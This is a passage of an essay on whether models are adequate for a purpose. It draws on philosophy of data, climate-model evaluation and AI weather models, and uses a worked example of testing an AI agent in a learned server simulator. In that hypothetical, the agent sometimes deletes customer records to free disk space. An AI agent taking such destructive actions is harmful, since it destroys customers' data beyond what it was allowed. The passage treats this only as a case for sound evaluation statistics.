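It also matters who sets the purpose. The Yucca Mountain modellers counted a model as adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues asked whether the regulations were adequate. Parker's definitions don't settle that question because they take the goal as given. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that assessors set the standard of evidence before the test where they can, and justify it by how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Others can then at least see the choice and dispute it.

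### When makers and users are different people

Bokulich and Parker (2021) argue in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* that data, like models, should be judged by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. For example, the amount of rain a gauge catches depends on the wind as well as the rainfall. Its readings need correcting before they give a good estimate of rainfall, but a meteorologist who already knows the rainfall can use the uncorrected readings to estimate the wind.

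In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a bad standard for evaluating data when different people generate and use them. This separation could cause trouble because the people who make a dataset may not know what others will do with it, and the users may not know what happened to the data beforehand.

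She writes about data, but the same problem could arise for learned simulators. The Qwen Team can't foresee every test people might run in its simulated terminals, and a tester outside the team may not know which recordings the simulator learned from or which faults its builders noticed.

Parker's account already provides part of an answer, because it allows an evaluator to measure a model's accuracy in various respects before anyone has chosen a purpose, and later users can draw on those measurements. Bokulich and Parker similarly stress that a dataset's history of processing and reuse matters to anyone reusing it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* would have providers supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limitations, and deployers show that it suits their own setting. For a simulator, this division works only if the builders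 measured what the tester needs to know. An average score for realistic terminal output, for instance, is weak evidence of how the simulator behaves when a disk is full. If the builders did not measure what the tester needs, Wallis's objection applies in practice, because neither side has enough evidence to judge adequacy, even if the simulator's quality does depend on its purpose.

### One simulator, four purposes

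*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) cites the UVA/Padova simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, which regulators have accepted for a restricted purpose only. A simulated AI test can serve several purposes that need very different evidence.

The developer from the earlier example, whose agent sometimes deletes a customer's records to free disk space, has a learned simulator of her company's servers. Only her goal changes here; the target, the users, the circumstances and the basic method of running the agent and counting deletions stay the same.

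**Showing that a behaviour can occur.** She may only want to know whether the agent would delete records in some situation it could really meet. One realistic run can be enough, even if the simulator produces nonsense in most others. She can read the transcript and check that a real server could have produced each message in that order. Better still, she can put a disposable real machine into the same state and run the agent there. But a thousand runs without a deletion would not show that the agent could never delete records.

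**Ranking two agents.** Now she wants to know which of two agents deletes records less often. The ranking can be wrong even if every scene in the simulator is possible, because the scenes may come up in the wrong proportions. Agent A below, from the earlier example, deletes records mostly when the server reports a backup. Agent B is slightly more likely to delete them when there is no backup.

| | Deletes if backup reported | Deletes if no backup reported | Overall, simulated servers (90% report a backup) | Overall, real servers (20% report a backup) |
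|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 10% | 73% | 24% |
| Agent B | 30% | 40% | 31% | 38% |

The simulator makes B look much safer than A, but A is safer on real servers. Before trusting a ranking, the developer has to check that the simulator correctly ranks a set of agents whose real deletion rates she already knows. Those agents should fail for reasons similar to the new agents' reasons. If they all behaved like A, the simulator could rank them perfectly and still rank B wrongly.

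**Estimating a rate.** If a customer asks how often the agent will delete records, the simulator needs to be calibrated, meaning that its rates match the real ones. A simulator can rank agents correctly without being calibrated. If three agents have real rates of 2%, 4% and 8% and the simulator doubles each one, the ranking is right but all three rates are wrong. To check calibration, the developer needs a large random sample of real tasks. If she sees 10 deletions in 100 real tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%, so she couldn't tell whether a simulator that gives a rate of 6% is more accurate than one that gives 16%. She would also have to repeat the comparison when the agent changes, since a new agent may respond differently to the same faults in the simulator.

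**Bounding a rare harm.** Finally, suppose the agent may go into service only if it deletes records in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly that, the probability of seeing no deletion in n independent runs would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^n,

which falls to 5% at about n = 300,000. So 300,000 runs without a deletion would support the bound at the usual 95% level. A fast simulator can deliver them, but the bound then applies to simulated servers. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 real tasks the server is in a state that the simulator never generates, and that the agent deletes the records in half of those cases. The real rate is then at least 1 in 20,000, five times the limit, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term content validity for coverage of all the relevant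 aspects of what a test is about, which is exactly what this test lacks.

Accurate estimates of ordinary rates give little reassurance here. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when the rate is 10%, but it is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 100,000. Testing the simulator directly would take hundreds of thousands of real tasks, which the simulator was meant to make unnecessary. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on evidence from its construction, its components and indirect tests. For example, she can check whether the recordings include the unusual states that preceded past accidents, and whether the simulator reproduces accidents that she left out of its training.

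A simulator can also be adequate for the fourth purpose but not the third. If it reliably exaggerates how often agents delete records, its rates are wrong, but an agent that stays below the limit in the simulator would also stay below it in reality. The developer would have to show that the simulator exaggerates in rare cases too, which is difficult for the same reasons as before.

A developer who can't tell whether the real rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000 may still know enough to act. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* advises assessors who face several credible possibilities to ask whether the same action would be justified under each. At either rate, the developer could take away the agent's permission to delete customer records if the agent can do its job without that permission.

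## How does climate science judge models of a future nobody has observed?

A developer could in principle check her simulator's estimate of a rare harm by running hundreds of thousands of real tasks. Climate scientists cannot yet check a projection of the global temperature in 2090 against observations, so they have had to find substitutes for a direct test.

Climate scientists mainly use simulations built on equations for the movement of air, water and heat. They supply a forcing, a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses to space, and the model computes how the climate responds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used five main scenarios of future forcing in its sixth assessment. Under the highest scenario, IPCC (2021) projected that 2081–2100 would very likely be 2.4°C to 4.8°C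 warmer than 1995–2014.

Nobody can test that projection directly. The forcing would be larger than any in the instrumental record, so no measurements show how the climate responds to it. The projected period is decades away, and the first few years reveal little because natural variation hides the trend. When modellers ran one Canadian model 50 times, the global temperature of a single year varied by almost 0.4°C between runs, even excluding the most extreme runs. A projection also predicts only what will happen if the forcing follows a certain path, and at most one of the five scenarios will happen. If emissions fall sooner, nobody will be able to test the projection for the highest scenario.

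### A good fit to the recorded climate

Scientists most often evaluate a climate model by measuring how well its results fit observations, according to *Building confidence in climate model projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017). The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that such fits confirm climate models. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that they might confirm only that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and warned that this makes evaluation considerably more complicated. A scientist would then have to explain why a model's success in reproducing, say, last century's rainfall is relevant to its projection of warming in 2090.

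The connection between a model's simulation of today's climate and its projection of future change is often weak. The climate scientist Reto Knutti has pointed out that, across models, present-day temperature correlates only slightly with future warming. So a model that gets today's temperatures right may be no better than the others at projecting how much they will change.

Tuning weakens the evidence further. Modellers adjust the numbers in their simplified formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes until the simulated climate looks realistic. Hindcasts, which simulate periods already on record, are therefore not always independent of the tuning, as Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*.

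Two models can also reach the same past by different routes. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 3 watts per square metre of forcing, and aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, have offset part of it by reflecting sunlight. Model A has weak aerosol cooling and warms by 0.5°C per watt. Model B has strong aerosol cooling and warms by 0.8°C per watt:

A: 0.5 × (3 − 1.00) = 1.0°C

B: 0.8 × (3 − 1.75) = 1.0°C

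Models A and B both match an observed warming of 1°C. If greenhouse forcing then rises to 6 watts and the pollution disappears, model A gives 3.0°C of warming and model B gives 4.8°C. The past warming was equally likely under either model, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

Scientists learn more from a model that fits past climate badly than from one that fits it well. If a model can't reproduce the last century's warming even after tuning, it probably has a fault that also affects its projections for the next century.

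### Single processes and ancient climates

Scientists can also test one process at a time. A large volcanic eruption, for example, cools the planet for several years, so modellers can compare the simulated and measured cooling. This helps distinguish models A and B, because they respond differently to a forcing that scientists can estimate separately. But a brief shock mostly reveals the fast parts of the response, and the deep ocean takes far longer to adjust. A process may also work differently in a warmer world, and parts of a model that pass their own tests can still produce errors when combined.

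Ancient climates let scientists test models against larger and longer changes. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air held much less carbon dioxide, and ice covered much of North America and northern Europe. Modellers tune their models mainly to the modern climate, so the ice age is a fairly independent test. But the data are uncertain, because scientists have to infer temperatures from traces in ice and sediment. A model that simulates the ice age correctly could also still be wrong about the future, because clouds may behave differently on a warmer planet.

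### Old projections checked against later warming

The earliest projections are now old enough to check. Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Modellers couldn't have tuned their models to those temperatures, which hadn't been measured yet. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

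This comparison mixes two kinds of error, because a projection can fail through bad physics or through a bad guess about future emissions. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly temperature responded to forcing, using

implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 passed.

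The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published the best-known of the failed projections in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than actual forcing, largely because they had expected more methane and halocarbons. Relative to forcing, the model's warming was about 21% too strong (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

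Some models from the early 1970s had the opposite problem. They left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so they responded too strongly to forcing, and they left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was too weak. These errors partly cancelled, and the projected temperatures were about right. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperatures but failed the test of its response to forcing.

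This is probably the best direct evidence that climate models get the response of global temperature roughly right, but it is weaker than "14 out of 17" suggests. The projections came from 11 papers and three IPCC reports, and three of them came from Hansen's 1988 model, so they are not 17 independent tests. They also concern one quantity, under forcings much smaller than those of the highest scenario for 2100. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that the models that did well are obsolete, and the models in use today are too new to be tested in the same way.

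### Emergent constraints

Scientists can sometimes learn more from present observations by comparing models with each other. They look for something observable that varies from model to model in step with the projected change, and they call such a relationship an emergent constraint. For example, models that simulate faster warming since 1970 tend to project more warming in future. Researchers fit a line across the models,

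future warming = a + b × warming since 1970,

and put the observed warming into it. Suppose models with 0.2°C of warming per decade since 1970 project another 3°C, and models with 0.3°C per decade project 4.5°C. An observed rate of 0.2°C would then favour the lower projection.

The choice of period matters because global aerosol cooling changed much less after 1970 than before, so the warming since then mostly reflects greenhouse gases. Model B's faults would no longer cancel over that period, and it would warm too fast. The IPCC reports that constraints of this kind have substantially narrowed the range of projected warming in the two latest generations of models.

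But the line describes the models, and the real climate may not lie on it. If every model omits the same process, the estimate can be wrong even when the relationship is tight. With a few dozen models and thousands of observable quantities, some correlations will also arise by chance, so a constraint deserves more trust when it has a physical explanation.

Researchers often use a "perfect model" test to check methods for constraining or weighting models. They treat one model as the real world, apply the method to the others, and see whether it predicts the chosen model's future. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that some weighting methods have passed such tests, but it also raises the objection that all models differ fundamentally from the real climate and share limitations, so predicting another model gives only limited confidence about predicting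 the Earth.

### Putting the evidence together

Baumberger and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy, its agreement with other models and its support from background knowledge are not strictly sufficient, even together, to show that the model is adequate for long-term projections. Each gives a reason to think it is adequate, and further information can strengthen that reason. The reasons contribute to a complex non-deductive argument, meaning one whose conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true.

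This matches how the substitutes work, since each can fill some of another's gaps. The global temperature record can't distinguish model A from model B, but aerosol measurements might. A constraint that holds across models is weak evidence until there is a physical explanation for it. But the scheme doesn't determine how strong the whole argument is, so two scientists could accept all the same evidence and disagree about how confident to be.

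Scientists could also count the same evidence twice. In a study of how scientists combine projections from several models, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) were concerned that scientists use the same datasets to develop models, evaluate them, and then weight or rank them.

### The models that warmed too much

A new generation of models soon forced climate scientists to decide how much to rely on these substitutes. Research groups run their models on the same scenarios in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth round is known as CMIP6. They compare, among other things, equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In CMIP6 it ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The Carbon Brief guest post *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% were more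 sensitive than any model of the previous generation.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes these models as having excellent pedigrees, sophisticated physics and good results on a range of measures. Their developers considered them at least as good as earlier models. But according to the Carbon Brief article, many studies suggested that the most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it. The IPCC used several lines of evidence to reach a best estimate of 3°C for sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

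Until then the IPCC had mostly weighted all models equally, a practice known as model democracy. For global temperature, it now averaged the results of three studies that had used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 models, and combined that average with results from a much simpler model based on the assessed climate sensitivity.

The simple model mainly needs two numbers: how much more heat the Earth loses to space and how much more the ocean takes up for each degree of warming. The IPCC took the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide as 4.0 watts per square metre. If the eventual warming is 3°C, the Earth must lose 4.0 / 3 ≈ 1.33 watts per square metre more for each degree. If the Earth has warmed by only 1.8°C at the time of doubling, while the ocean is still absorbing heat, the two numbers must add up to 4.0 / 1.8 ≈ 2.22, so the ocean accounts for about 0.89.

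The result was a set of ranges that differ from those of the models themselves. The table gives the warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100.

| Scenario | CMIP6 models, 5–95% range | IPCC's very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | 0.6–2.0°C | 0.5–1.5°C |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 1.4–3.0°C | 1.2–2.6°C |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 2.2–4.7°C | 2.0–3.7°C |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 2.7–5.7°C | 2.4–4.8°C |

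The narrower temperature range also helps with September Arctic sea ice and many climate extremes, which change roughly in line with global temperature. Rainfall over land, atmospheric circulation and the strength of El Niño don't follow temperature so simply, and the IPCC had no robust evidence for constraining them, so it relied on the CMIP6 projections and expert judgement. By default, it assumed that the range covering 90% of the models had only about a 66% chance of containing the true value. For a bell curve, this means treating the real uncertainty as about 1.7 times as wide as the spread of the models.

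*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* presents treating variables differently as an example of judging whether a model is adequate for a purpose. A model can warm too much and still be informative about other changes. Carbon Brief gives the example of drought in the southwest of North America. Projections there differ widely for reasons largely unrelated to climate sensitivity, so excluding the hot models from a drought study would lose information and gain little.

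They suggest two ways around the problem. One is to drop models whose warming when CO2 doubles lies outside 1.4°C to 2.2°C. This reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures but discards 40% of the models. The other is to keep every model and compare them all at the same amount of warming, say 2°C, whatever year each one reaches it. Early warming in a hot model then doesn't inflate the projected effects. But planners also need to know when 2°C will arrive, which requires a separate estimate.

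In a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to discounting the hot models at all. There is a good case for keeping them at least for planning against unlikely disasters. The IPCC's very likely range leaves roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity is above 5°C, and planners concerned with that risk need to know what such a world would be like. The Carbon Brief article also supports using the hot models for this purpose.

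Selecting models by how well they simulate the past can also go wrong. In its previous assessment, the IPCC chose a subset of models to project Arctic sea ice partly on this basis. Later research showed that natural variation had distorted the choice, because a model may match a few decades of ice when its random fluctuations happen to resemble the real ones.

### When is agreement among models evidence?

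*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) notes that climate science is unusual in treating each model as a plausible representation of the climate. Scientists usually treat competing models of the same thing as rivals. If each model is plausible, it makes sense to look at what most of them project. On its maps, the IPCC marks a change as robust where at least two thirds of the models show a change larger than natural variation and at least 80% agree on its direction.

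Every climate model contains false assumptions. The argument for trusting agreement is that if models with different false assumptions give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. It more likely comes from what the models have in common, which may be physics they all get right but may also include shared mistakes.

Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examines when agreement among climate models would show that a prediction is likely to be true, justify much greater confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. She calls her findings "disappointing". For predictions about future climate that scientists are still unsure of, none of the arguments she considers works with today's models. The models may all leave out relevant processes, and many simplify the same processes in the same risky way.

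A little arithmetic shows how much shared error matters. Suppose n models each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of the models' average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

That is the variance one would get from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With 20 models and r = 0.5, this comes to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Averaging reduces the part of the error that is peculiar to each model, but the shared part stays. Adding more models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

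The spread of the models' projections doesn't reveal the problem. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1°C and r = 0.5, the 20 projections will typically scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.7°C. A scientist who assumed the errors were independent would put the uncertainty of the average at 0.7 / √20 ≈ 0.16°C. The correct figure is √(10.5 / 20) ≈ 0.72°C, more than four times as large. Nobody can calculate r for warming in 2090, because the errors will be unknown until then.

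Researchers can at least check which climate models share components. In one check on the previous generation of models, they counted models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as a single model. The IPCC reports that this changed the average and range of global warming by much less than 0.1°C, but substantially changed how much the models agreed about El Niño. So the same set of models can overlap more for one quantity than for another. The check doesn't detect mistakes that teams made independently, such as leaving out the same process.

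In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) propose giving less weight to models that perform badly or largely duplicate others. They expect this to use the information better than equal weighting does, but concede that the right measures of performance remain hard to find. The IPCC holds that no universal, robust weighting method exists yet.

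Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks Parker and others blame the wrong thing. He argues that agreement can be strong evidence even if the models are poor and far from independent. In his example, ten models agree that sensitivity lies within a certain range. Each is only 1.5 times as likely to give such a result if the range is right as if it is wrong. If they were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. To allow for shared error, Dethier supposes that the range's being wrong would explain the agreement between the models five times as well as its being right. The ratio is then

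1.5¹⁰ / 5 ≈ 12,

which would raise a probability of 50% to about 92%.

The example depends heavily on the divisor of five. If the ten models were exact copies, the ratio would have to be 1.5, the same as for one model. As a rough comparison, ten models with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. The ratio would then be 1.5¹·⁸, or about 2.1, which raises a probability of 50% only to about 68%. Dethier shows that dependent models can provide strong evidence, but doesn't show that climate models do.

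He also points out that, in the cases scientists have been able to check, models have had larger errors where they disagree more. If models were prone to agree on falsehoods, their errors should be largest where they agree most. This finding is a reason to give agreement some weight, though it comes from conditions that scientists could observe.

Dethier and Parker disagree less than this suggests. Dethier accepts that agreement fails for most questions at the forefront of climate science, because answering them means choosing between overlapping ranges. If every model puts sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, every model also puts it between 1°C and 5°C, so agreement can't favour either range. To choose, scientists have to look at how the estimates are distributed within the range, which requires statistics and some idea of how large the errors are. Agreement therefore helps most with broad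 questions, such as whether the world will warm at all.

### What carries over to tests of AI systems

AI developers can separate situations from responses much as Hausfather and colleagues separated forcing from response. The agent that deleted customer records in 73% of simulated tasks would do so in only 24% of real ones, because fewer real servers have a backup. A developer who compared only these totals would think the test was worthless. If she also compared the backup rates, she would find that the test reproduced the agent's responses correctly but used the wrong mix of situations, and she would know what to fix. The 73% forecast was still wrong for a customer who relied on it, just as Hansen's was for anyone who planned for the temperatures he predicted.

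Testers can treat a flawed simulation the way climate scientists treated the hot models. If a simulated shop makes its customers too patient, a tester can give less weight to its success rates and still use it to study how an agent handles refund requests, provided she has checked that the customers' patience has little effect on how the agent handles them.

Shared errors may matter even more for learned simulators than for climate models. Suppose a tester runs an agent against five simulated customers and the results agree. If all five use the same language model or were trained on the same recordings, their errors could easily have a correlation of 0.8. They would then count as only 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent simulators. Unlike a climate scientist, the tester can often estimate this correlation by comparing the simulators' errors on tasks for which she has real results.

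Much less of the background knowledge carries over. Climate models rest on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, which will still hold in a climate nobody has seen. The tuned formulas for clouds may not hold there, but the laws limit how wrong the whole model can be. No comparable laws govern what a customer will type next, so a developer has to rely more on observations to support her model.

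Those observations are also much easier to get. Hausfather and colleagues checked Hansen's projection against 29 years of temperatures, while a shop can often compare a predicted refund rate with real conversations within weeks, correct the simulator and predict again. A developer who can do this has little excuse for relying on a good fit to old recordings. The advantage shrinks if she replaces the agent before enough real cases have come in. It disappears for harms too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and there she has less theory than a climate scientist to make up for the missing observations.

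## Can a model learned from data, with no theory behind it, earn the same trust?

How much credibility a simulator loses by having no theory behind it depends on how much theory gives to other simulations. In Eric Winsberg's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation is "downward" because it usually starts from an accepted theory, such as fluid dynamics, which helps to justify the results. It is "motley" because modellers also need approximations, programming tricks and even fictions, such as treating a fluid as far more viscous than it is. It is "autonomous" because people mostly simulate things they have few observations of, so they can't fully justify the results by comparing them with observations.

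Winsberg thinks much of the remaining justification comes from practice. Following Ian Hacking's work on laboratory experiments, he argues that modelling techniques gain credibility through long use. The justification for a simulation can therefore come from its theory, its builders' skill and the track record of its methods.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, object that none of this is new. Models physicists solve with pencil and paper also start from theory without following from it, and also contain idealisations. Building a model this way also isn't enough to make it credible. Real-business-cycle models in economics start from equilibrium theory, go beyond the data and use many approximations, yet economists don't generally trust their results.

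Winsberg answered that a theory of justification has to explain the three features, which do not themselves justify anything. He also thinks their combination is new. Frigg and Reiss agree with him that one thing is new. When a computed result disagrees with observation, the error may be in the model's assumptions or in the calculation, and modellers often can't test the two separately.

The economic example shows that only good theory adds credibility. A learned weather model gives up well-tested laws of motion, while a learned simulator of customers gives up much less because its builders had no comparable laws to start from. Both can still draw on craft and track record. But the word "autonomous" fits learned models badly, because they need many observations, and their builders can hold some back to check the model. Learned models have the least support where observations are sparse, which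 is where scientists have traditionally relied on simulation.

### Kawamleh's argument about clouds

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh (2021) argues that nothing can fully replace theory. She discusses hybrid climate models, which still solve equations for how air moves but use a neural network for clouds.

The simplified formula that the network replaces assumes a physical relationship that scientists can check. Such formulas commonly assumed that air rises to form heaped clouds only where the atmosphere is unstable. Observations published in 1979 showed less of this rising air where the atmosphere was more unstable, which lowered confidence in models that relied on the assumption.

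A model with a much finer grid can calculate large clouds directly, but it is too slow to run for the whole globe over many years. Researchers have therefore trained networks to imitate the fine model's output, and put them in place of the formula. Kawamleh's objection has five steps:

1. Scientists can make a model more reliable outside its data by improving its representation of a process, or by checking that representation against observations.
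2. A network that only maps inputs to outputs represents no process, directly or indirectly, so scientists can do neither.
3. They can then judge the network only by its fit, meaning how closely its output matches the fine model's.
4. A good fit is weak evidence, because training consists of improving the fit. Modellers had also tuned the fine model to match observations, which makes it even harder to say why the network fits.
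5. Replacing formulas with networks therefore makes projections of a new climate less reliable.

Her main example is an experiment that Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine published in 2018. Their nine-layer network learned from 140 million samples, about a year of simulated weather. In runs of up to 50 years, the hybrid model reproduced the average climate and its variability, and it conserved energy well. It also ran stably when they changed sea surface temperatures by up to 3°C, but with a change of 4°C, the tropical rain belt blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared in the air above. Rasp and his colleagues concluded that the network couldn't handle temperatures higher than those in its training data.

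Kawamleh lists three more studies, from 2018 to 2020, in which networks failed to generalise. One used the Lorenz equations, a small chaotic system, rather than clouds. These experiments are few and early, and they don't isolate the cause she proposes. The 2018 network represented no process, but its training data also contained no climate that warm. When Rasp and his colleagues trained a network on simulated weather from both the original climate and the one 4°C warmer, its results for the warmer climate stayed close to the fine model's. That network represented no process either, so missing data explain the 2018 failure at least as well as missing theory does.

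Her second step is also open to dispute. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that such networks represent their targets, since their inputs and outputs stand for real quantities such as temperature. But he finds no good reason to believe that the units and weights in between correspond to particular parts of the target. He compares networks to highly idealised models such as lattice gases, which reproduce the flow of a fluid using points on a grid that no real fluid has. On this view, networks differ from formulas only in degree. Kawamleh, however, wants scientists to check the units and weights, which nobody can interpret, and Duede's argument gives them no way to do so.

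### Understanding in degrees

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Equation-based simulations are opaque because nobody can follow every step of the calculation. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) explains that neural networks are more opaque because training sets millions of weights automatically, and inspecting those weights afterwards doesn't easily reveal which patterns the predictions depend on.

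Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding climate change with statistical downscaling and machine learning*, reply that understanding is not all or nothing. They judge how much understanding a model provides by five criteria:

- whether users can learn to anticipate its behaviour by varying its inputs and settings;
- how well it captures the relevant physical processes;
- how well its output matches observations;
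- whether its output is consistent with physical laws and other background knowledge;
- whether users know the limits within which it applies.

Climate scientists use statistical methods to derive local climate from global models, and these methods, like machine learning, rely on relationships that don't come from physics. Jebeile and colleagues conclude that machine learning isn't necessarily a radical break. ECMWF's machine-learning weather model, AIFS, matches observations well, but it follows physical laws less well because it doesn't enforce conservation of mass, and it represents processes poorly.

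This is a good reply to the claim that networks provide no understanding at all, but a weaker reply to Kawamleh, because Jebeile and colleagues agree that matching the available data isn't enough for conditions beyond those data. Their last criterion is probably the most useful here. A model with narrow limits still provides some understanding if its users know where the limits are, but those limits are hard to find in a network.

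### Trust from a record

Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 that we can trust a simulation without such insight. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, roughly one that gives correct results most of the time. She doesn't have to know why it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, checks that small changes don't change the results much, expert knowledge, and past successes and failures.

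Weather models suit this view well, since forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather a few days later. But Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the view doesn't explain how to combine the different kinds of evidence, or for what range of cases that evidence shows a model to be reliable. Their example is the cloud network's failure at 4°C.

A single success rate can hide such a limit. Suppose a model is right in 95% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and that only 1% of the checked cases were unfamiliar. Its overall rate is

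0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 20% = 94.25%,

which gives little sign of trouble. If conditions change and 20% of cases become unfamiliar, the rate falls to 80%.

Symons and Horner raise a related problem for all scientific software. With ordinary statistics, we can infer an error rate from a sample when we know something about how errors are distributed. A large program can have more than 100 million paths through its code, far too many to test, and a fault may affect only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Ramón Alvarado's objection that users of a tool need to know how it fails, which they can't learn from a count of past successes.

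Barberousse and Vorms argue that we may rely on a simulation because our trust in the experts, methods and mathematics behind it carries over to its output. Symons and Alvarado deny that this trust carries over automatically. Even though the rules of arithmetic are sound, we want to know how well a person calculates before we trust her results. Likewise, we need to test the simulation itself before we trust its output.

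Their objection also applies to models built on equations, but it is particularly useful for learned ones. Many AI weather models learn from the ERA5 dataset, which is partly the output of a physics-based model, so one might expect that model's physics to carry over to them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this for one physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of air in a tropical cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre roughly balances the forces from the curved path of the wind and the rotation of the Earth:

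g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The strongest storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation at every distance. In forecasts from FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on ERA5, the equation did not hold within about 200 km of the centre. The network had therefore not learned this relationship from its data, which supports Symons and Alvarado's argument.

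### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The same study tested extrapolation directly. Sun and his colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. They then used these copies to forecast the 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest class, under a pressure threshold suited to ERA5.

| Training data | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
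|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of samples, none with strong storms | About the same as with full data |
| No strong storms | The 25% with storms of roughly Category 3 to 5 anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with such storms in the western Pacific | Partly successful in the western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with such storms in the North Atlantic | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

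The second version is a control, which shows that having less data didn't cause the third version's failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts made with full training data reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, to about Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and the standard scores didn't reveal it either, because all three versions forecast global weather and weaker storms about equally well.

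The failure also shows that a single variable's range is a poor guide to where extrapolation begins. The third version was still trained on plenty of storms outside the tropics with central pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. They didn't help, probably because contrasts between warm and cold air drive them, while heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms in the test.

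These results bear on Kawamleh's explanation. The version trained on the full data forecast strong storms much better than the version trained without them, but its winds fitted the physical balance no better. The difference in their forecasts therefore seems to come from the missing examples rather than from a failure to learn the balance. For this reason, Sun and colleagues doubt that forcing a network to obey the balance would be enough. Kawamleh could still reply that a model with the right equations wouldn't have needed the examples.

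FourCastNet is an early model, and the team tested only one kind of event. They expect other models that learn in a similar way to have the same limit, but describe this as speculation. An earlier comparison, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), suggests a similar limit in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China. Pangu-Weather forecast storm tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

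### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counts a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event.

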